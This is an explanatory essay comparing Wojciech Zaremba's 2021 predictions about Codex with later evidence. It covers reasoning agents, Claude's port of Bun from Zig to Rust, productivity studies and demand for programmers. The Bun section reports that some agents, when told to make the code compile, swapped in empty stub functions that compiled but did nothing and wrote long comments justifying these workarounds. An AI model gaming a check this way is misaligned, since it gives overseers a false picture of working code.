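Zaremba said he would ultimately like to build a system whose answer was good enough that people would wait five minutes for it. He was talking about robots at the time. A robot has to react at once, which limits how large its model can be and how long it can take to compute a response, and Zaremba found this frustrating. He recalled that a colleague's model had seemed much better than the others at solving the Rubik's cube, but it was the same model running on a faster laptop, so its commands reached the robot's hand with less delay.

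This was probably the most distinctive of the three ideas, at least as an aim for a product. His own team had optimised Codex for speed. A Copilot suggestion is of little use if the programmer has already typed the line. Researchers did know that extra time could help. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo chose better moves when they searched for longer, and Codex solved far more problems in a hundred tries than in one. But Zaremba was expressing a wish, and he did not explain how a model could use five minutes well.

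The products stayed fast for some time. GitHub made Copilot generally available to individual programmers in June 2022, as a paid tool that still completed code as they typed. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, withdrew the Codex models from its API and pointed developers to its general chat models. At the 2025 launch, an OpenAI researcher said GPT-4 had been by far the best programming model in the world when it was released. So OpenAI had little reason to keep a separate model for code.

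The change to slower answers came in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1, which wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The codex-1 model was a version of o3, a successor to o1. OpenAI brought back the Codex name in April 2025 for an agent that ran on the user's computer, and used it again in May for one that ran on OpenAI's machines. Most tasks for the May version took between 1 and 30 minutes, a range that includes Zaremba's five minutes.

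Users could do other things while the agent worked. One presenter at the launch said that it took about 30 seconds to hand over a task, and that they then went back to their messages until the agent had finished. Others started several agents at once. A colleague said that people could do this from a phone, which Zaremba had wanted to do with Word documents. At the same launch, the 2021 model was described as "little more than a smart autocomplete".

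By March 2026 more than 2 million people were using the Codex agent each week, and in July OpenAI merged the Codex app with the ChatGPT desktop app. Copilot also now does more than complete lines of code. Since early 2026 some of its subscribers have been able to assign a task on GitHub to Copilot's own agent, to Codex or to Claude, and compare the results. OpenAI supplied the only model for the first Copilot but now competes with other suppliers inside the product.

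### The Bun port

In May 2026, Claude translated Bun, a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from Zig to Rust in 11 days, as Jarred Sumner describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Sumner had created Bun in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage the computer's memory themselves, which had led to a steady stream of crashes and memory leaks. Rust prevents many such errors automatically, but translating the 535,496 lines of code by hand would have halted other work for about a year.

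Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, Sumner set the agents to work on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated a file, two more looked for mistakes, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the new code, without the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. At peak, about 64 copies were working at once.

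None of the code worked at first. The compiler, which turns Rust into code a computer can run, found about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. They then worked through Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Two days after the first full round of automatic testing, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. By 14 May the new version passed the tests on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner confirmed that the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests.

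At first, some agents used commands that interfered with other agents' work. When Sumner asked them to make the whole program compile, Claude replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins that compiled but didn't do the job. It also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours. Willison (2026) called the project an "extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

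The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would otherwise have needed about a year to do the port. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the results are easy to check because the code is public and in use. The new version fixed 128 bugs. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes.

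The port suited this way of working unusually well. The old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and its tests were written in TypeScript, so they also worked for the Rust version. Most new software has neither advantage. Even so, 19 faults got past the tests and reviews, and Sumner's team had to fix them later. One came from a command that looked almost the same in both languages. In Zig, it always ran the code inside it. In Rust, it did so only in the version programmers use during development, so the fault appeared in the version users received.

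## Zaremba's predictions about programmers and the evidence since, 2021 to 2026

In August 2021 Zaremba said that Codex already let programmers work more than twice as fast, and that tools like it would let many more people program. Researchers have since measured programmers' speed many times, and their results range from a large gain to a loss. There is less evidence on how many newcomers now build software. Brockman separately predicted that demand for programmers would rise.

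### The claim of doubled speed

In a Wired column, *OpenAI Is Making Coding As Easy As Talking to a Smart Speaker*, Levy (2021) reported Zaremba as saying that OpenAI's tests showed programmers producing software "more than two times faster" with Codex. Levy did not say how many programmers took part, what they built or how OpenAI timed them, so readers can't check the figure from the column. HumanEval can't be used to check it either, because it involved no programmers. The best available test is to compare the figure with later experiments.

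The closest comparison dates from May and June 2022, when Codex still powered Copilot. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, recruited 95 freelance programmers and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript. A random draw decided who got Copilot. In each group 35 people finished, in an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it. That is 55.8% less time, which is a larger gain in speed than it may sound:

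speed with Copilot ÷ speed without it = 1 / (1 − 0.558) ≈ 2.3

This agrees with what Zaremba said. But the sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the time saved runs from 21% to 89%, so the tool could have made participants anywhere from about 1.3 to 9 times as fast. The task also suited the tool, because it was short and new, it came with twelve tests that participants could see, and the pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), the result became the most repeated productivity number in the literature the review covers.

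By contrast, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that programmers working on large projects they already knew took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, paid 16 developers to complete 246 real tasks on open-source projects. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average. They listed their tasks in advance, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

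Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. In the web-server experiment, participants underestimated their gain, guessing 35% on average. Programmers' own impressions are therefore a poor guide to how much time they save, and if OpenAI's tests relied on them, the result would be weak evidence.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025. In a February update, METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI now cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part before and by 4% for the newcomers, but both confidence intervals included zero.

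METR doesn't trust these figures, because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. It concluded that the true gain was probably larger than its estimate, but it couldn't say by how much.

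### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose target matched Zaremba's figure but did not come from him. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check and merge into the shared code. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

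The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that growth may have had causes other than AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's progress with that of coworkers in the same months, and attributed a 46% increase to AI. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet started using AI, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither of which was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. The study did not randomly assign developers to use AI, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

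The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Developers' output rose by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the gain could have been chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole explanation. Still, the difference fits METR's finding that AI did little to help people working on large, long-established programs.

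The extra code doubled the reviewers' load. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Programmers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring, though the changes could still contain faults that nobody had noticed yet. He and colleagues also say that their checks do not show what the added code was worth.

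### Why more code has not meant as much more software

Zaremba spoke of producing software, but most of these studies measured something narrower. The review *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) found that researchers use "productivity" to mean the time a task takes, developers' impressions, or counts of code and changes. These measures differ enough to explain much of the disagreement.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared several measures for the same people. Demirer had also worked on the 2022 Copilot experiment. The researchers used records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of code-completion tools, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone.

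| Measure | Amount with AI, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 times |

Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't release software directly. Even so, Zaremba appears to have been too cautious if judged by commits, but to have greatly exaggerated if judged by releases.

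Lines of code are the least informative measure, since a model can write 50 lines where 10 would do. Time per task avoids that problem if the researchers fix the tasks beforehand, but it doesn't measure whether the tasks were worth doing. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work 3 times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. One reason for the gap is that people take on low-value tasks because AI makes the tasks quick. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive data display that would have taken days to build by hand but adds little to the project.

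Writing code is also only part of a programmer's job. In OpenAI's *Codex is for Everyone* (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, the company's head of Codex, estimated that engineers spend perhaps 20% to 30% of their time on it. If the share is 25%, doubling the speed of coding cuts total time by 12.5%, so the engineer does about 1.14 times as much work. Even if coding took no time, the figure would be only 1.33. To double an engineer's output, AI has to help with the rest of the job too, including investigating faults, agreeing on designs and dealing with outages. Coding agents can now do some of this work, which was beyond the first Copilot.

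Demirer and colleagues put this in economic terms. They estimated the "elasticity of substitution" between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, a measure of how easily more of one can make up for a lack of the other. Their estimate was 0.25, which means not easily at all. For a single stage in which code and human effort matter equally, a simple version of their model is:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

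Code, effort and output all start at 1, and the exponent of −3 follows from the 0.25. If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and increasing it tenfold raises output by 26%. Further increases in code add almost nothing. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the example shows how a huge increase in code can produce a modest increase in finished software.

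The gains shrink again when the software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found more new apps overall but no rise in the total use of new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may not have found them yet. The researchers couldn't see software that companies build for their own use, which is a large part of the industry and may have benefited more.

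At the leading AI companies, the gains may already exceed what Zaremba described. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that this would mean each researcher's total output had more than doubled, if the new code was as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the calculation.

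Zaremba's figure was therefore realistic for short, self-contained tasks, which may well be what OpenAI tested, but it overstated how much more software working programmers would deliver with the tools of 2021.

### From punch cards to plain English

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Zaremba described Codex as the next step in making programming accessible to more people. The first programmers punched holes in cards to represent ones and zeros. Only a few specialists could do this, and some people doubted that the world needed more of them. Then came assembly language, which gives short names to the machine's basic operations, followed by C and then Java and Python, which hide progressively more of the machine's workings. Each step let more people program, and they built more technology. With Codex, he thought, people could use their own language instead of a specialised one. He wanted biologists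 who work on DNA, for example, to be able to program without spending a long time learning how.

The history is broadly right, although easier languages were not the only cause. Computers also became far cheaper, and the internet gave people many more reasons to write software. The comparison between Codex and a programming language is weaker. Python's fixed rules give each line one meaning, and a line that breaks them produces an error. A request in English can have several meanings, and the model's code follows one of them, often with no mention of the others.

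Suppose a biologist asks for the average activity of each gene in a table where the laboratory recorded failed measurements as 0. A program that included the zeros and one that left them out would both run without an error and produce believable numbers, but only one would answer the biologist's question. Someone who could read the code might notice the problem, but someone who had skipped learning to program, as Zaremba hoped, would have to know enough about the data to suspect the result.

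In this respect, using Codex is more like hiring a programmer than learning an easier language. Human programmers also misread requests, so their customers ask questions, try the product and send it back. Models can ask questions too, and today's agents can test their own work. But nobody can yet rely on a model's interpretation of English as much as programmers rely on the translation of Python into machine code, which they rarely read.

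Scientists are a good test of the biologist example. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 scientists who program. Students and less experienced programmers used AI most, as Zaremba would have expected, and most users preferred general chat tools such as ChatGPT to developer tools. The best predictor of how productive people felt was the number of lines of generated code they usually accepted at once. People who did little testing or code review also tended to feel more productive.

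Those results are concerning because accepting a lot of code at once is easiest for someone who doesn't check it. The survey did not measure whether the programs were correct, so it can't show that these scientists made more mistakes. But *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) notes that coding errors have already forced researchers to retract published findings in healthcare and public policy.

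O'Brien and colleagues also cite an experiment by Anthropic in which using an AI assistant impaired programmers' understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code. A biologist who relies on AI from the start may get a working program sooner but be slower to learn to judge it.

### People who do not program for a living

OpenAI's figures show that the Codex agent has spread beyond programmers. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026. About 20% of them, roughly a million people, were "knowledge workers" rather than developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. According to another OpenAI report, the number of non-developers using Codex rose 137-fold on personal accounts and 189-fold on business accounts between August 2025 and mid-2026.

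Increases that large usually start from a small number. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff and academics, found that fewer than 1% of the people using ChatGPT or Codex on personal accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days. On business accounts the share was 17.3%.

These figures are also a poor measure of what Zaremba predicted, because Johnston and colleagues sorted users by what they most often asked for, not by occupation. The fast-growing group of non-developers therefore consists mostly of people using Codex for something other than building software, such as reports and spreadsheets. The biologists Zaremba had in mind may be counted as developers, since that group includes anyone who mainly had Codex write programs.

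Sottiaux said that designers on the Codex team now change the product's code themselves instead of persuading engineers to do it. He also showed a map of San Francisco bakeries, with the price of each loaf, that Codex had researched and built in about ten minutes from spoken requests. Sottiaux had not looked at the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, managers had the largest gain of any group, about 86%, probably because many of them had previously written little code.

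A bakery map is a suitable project for someone who can't read code, because the worst result of a mistake would probably be paying too much for bread. Demirer and colleagues' figures would miss such a program because it would never appear in an app store. On this evidence, Zaremba was right that people could soon make useful programs without long study. But when a program produces a scientific result or runs a payroll, someone still has to be able to tell whether it is correct.

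### Brockman's claim about demand

Levy saw a problem with doubled speed, because a company whose ten programmers became twice as productive could dismiss five of them. According to Levy, Brockman replied that cheaper programming would lead people to automate many more tasks, so demand for programmers would rise. Zaremba had made a different prediction, that more people would be able to program, which would not necessarily help those who already did it for a living.

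Whether Brockman is right depends on how much more software people want when it becomes cheaper. If each programmer produces twice as much, companies need more programmers only if they want more than twice as much software. If they want 50% more, they need only seven or eight programmers for every ten they had before.

OpenAI staff still make a version of this argument. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, Alexander Embiricos, who works on Codex, said that most phone apps come from large teams and serve millions of people, and that demand for software will grow as it becomes practical to build it for one person or team. But demand for software can soar without creating any jobs for programmers if people make their own small programs, as Sottiaux did with the bakery map, so evidence for Zaremba's prediction weakens Brockman's case.

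Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists at Stanford, reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, so they were not describing a general collapse in employment. The figure also covers many kinds of exposed jobs, not just programming. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI would make companies compete for new programmers.

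Students seem to expect weaker demand for programmers. Business Standard reported in October 2026, citing National Student Clearinghouse data, that undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes had fallen by more than 12% that autumn, while undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose slightly. Over two years, these programmes had lost 18% of their undergraduates and 27% of their graduate students. Enrolment reflects what students expect, which may differ from what employers need. If Brockman turns out to be right, the fall in enrolment will make the shortage of programmers worse.
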